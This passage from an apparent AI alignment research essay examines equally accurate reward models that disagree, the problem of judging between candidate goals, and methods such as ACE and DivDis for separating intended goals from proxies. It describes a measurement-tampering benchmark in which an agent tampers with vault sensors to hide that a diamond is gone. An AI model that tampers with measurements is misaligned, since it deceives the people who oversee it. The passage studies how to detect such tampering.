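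### Equal accuracy, different answers

The Rashomon premise requires language models that are equally accurate but disagree on individual cases. The T5 reward models fit this description. Under Marx and colleagues' bound, two models with their 28.6% error rate could disagree on up to 57% of pairs. However, Eisenstein and colleagues measured disagreement on newly generated answers and didn't calculate ambiguity or discrepancy.

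In Apicella and colleagues' much smaller networks, ambiguity reached about 50%, and a fairly small group of the best models already accounted for most of the disagreement. There seems to be no comparable measurement for large fine-tuned language models, so it is unclear whether the same is true of them. Christian and colleagues connect their results to this literature because their ten reward models have similar benchmark scores but different values. However, they compare average rankings of words rather than individual decisions.

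Even finding equally accurate models can be difficult. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned one language model repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. The scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from a 1,000-question test. With the one-point margin that Marx and colleagues used, some of these runs would fall outside the Rashomon set by chance.

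### Who can judge the disagreements?

To choose between hypotheses, someone has to know the right answer in cases where the hypotheses disagree. Anyone can do this in CoinRun, because the two images show plainly different outcomes. But if two reward models disagree about a long proof or a large program, the person choosing may not be able to tell which is right.

Occasional mistakes do little harm if they are independent. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five independent judgements picks the wrong hypothesis only about 6% of the time. But more judgements don't help if the judge makes the same mistake as the proxy. For example, someone who prefers confident answers would consistently choose the hypothesis that rewards confidence over the one that rewards truth.

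*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turns this difficulty into a set of tasks. In one, a model must predict whether a diamond is still in a vault. On the trusted training data the sensors are always right, so the labels fit both "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report a diamond". On other data an agent may have tampered with the sensors, and a person who sees only their readings can't tell whether the diamond is there.

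Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on this vault task and on one with generated stories, using language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. ACE did better than DivDis on both tasks, by a wider margin on the stories. A method that looks for traces of tampering did best on both, though ACE came within one percentage point of it on the vault task.

The researchers didn't need a judge to choose between the heads. Agents in these tasks tamper only to hide a bad outcome, so when the two heads disagree, the one that predicts the bad outcome is always right. This method works only where the developer knows in advance in which direction the proxy errs.

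The ACE agent that pursued both goals in CoinRun also did not need a judge. It maximised the average of the two reward functions, which works because an agent can get the coin and then continue to the right. If an agent cannot achieve both goals, the average gives no reason to prefer either.

### When no hypothesis is the intended goal

Even a perfect judge can't choose a goal that isn't among the candidates. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier heads may learn to disagree about unrelated features while still fitting the labelled data. They hope that the boundaries of human concepts fall in gaps in the data, so that a classifier that avoids cutting through dense clusters tends to learn a human concept. That is plausible for smiles and coins, but less plausible for a goal such as being helpful, because answers range gradually from good to bad.

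The number of possible goals is a further difficulty. All of their experiments used two heads. With F heads and two classes, there are 2^F − 2 ways for the heads to disagree, which is 2 for two heads but 30 for five. If a 10% lower bound on the mix rate is spread evenly across those 30 patterns, each gets only about three of every 1,000 unlabelled examples. The commenter who proposed clustering also suspected that two classifiers wouldn't be enough to cover every way a concept might split.

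The intended goal may also be a combination of the candidates. Daniels and colleagues allow for this and expect distinct concepts to still be useful as building blocks, but their experiments only match each head to a single concept. Armstrong's *Concept Extrapolation* considers situations so extreme that the original concept hardly makes sense, such as defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. People would then have to decide what the goal should mean before they could label any examples.
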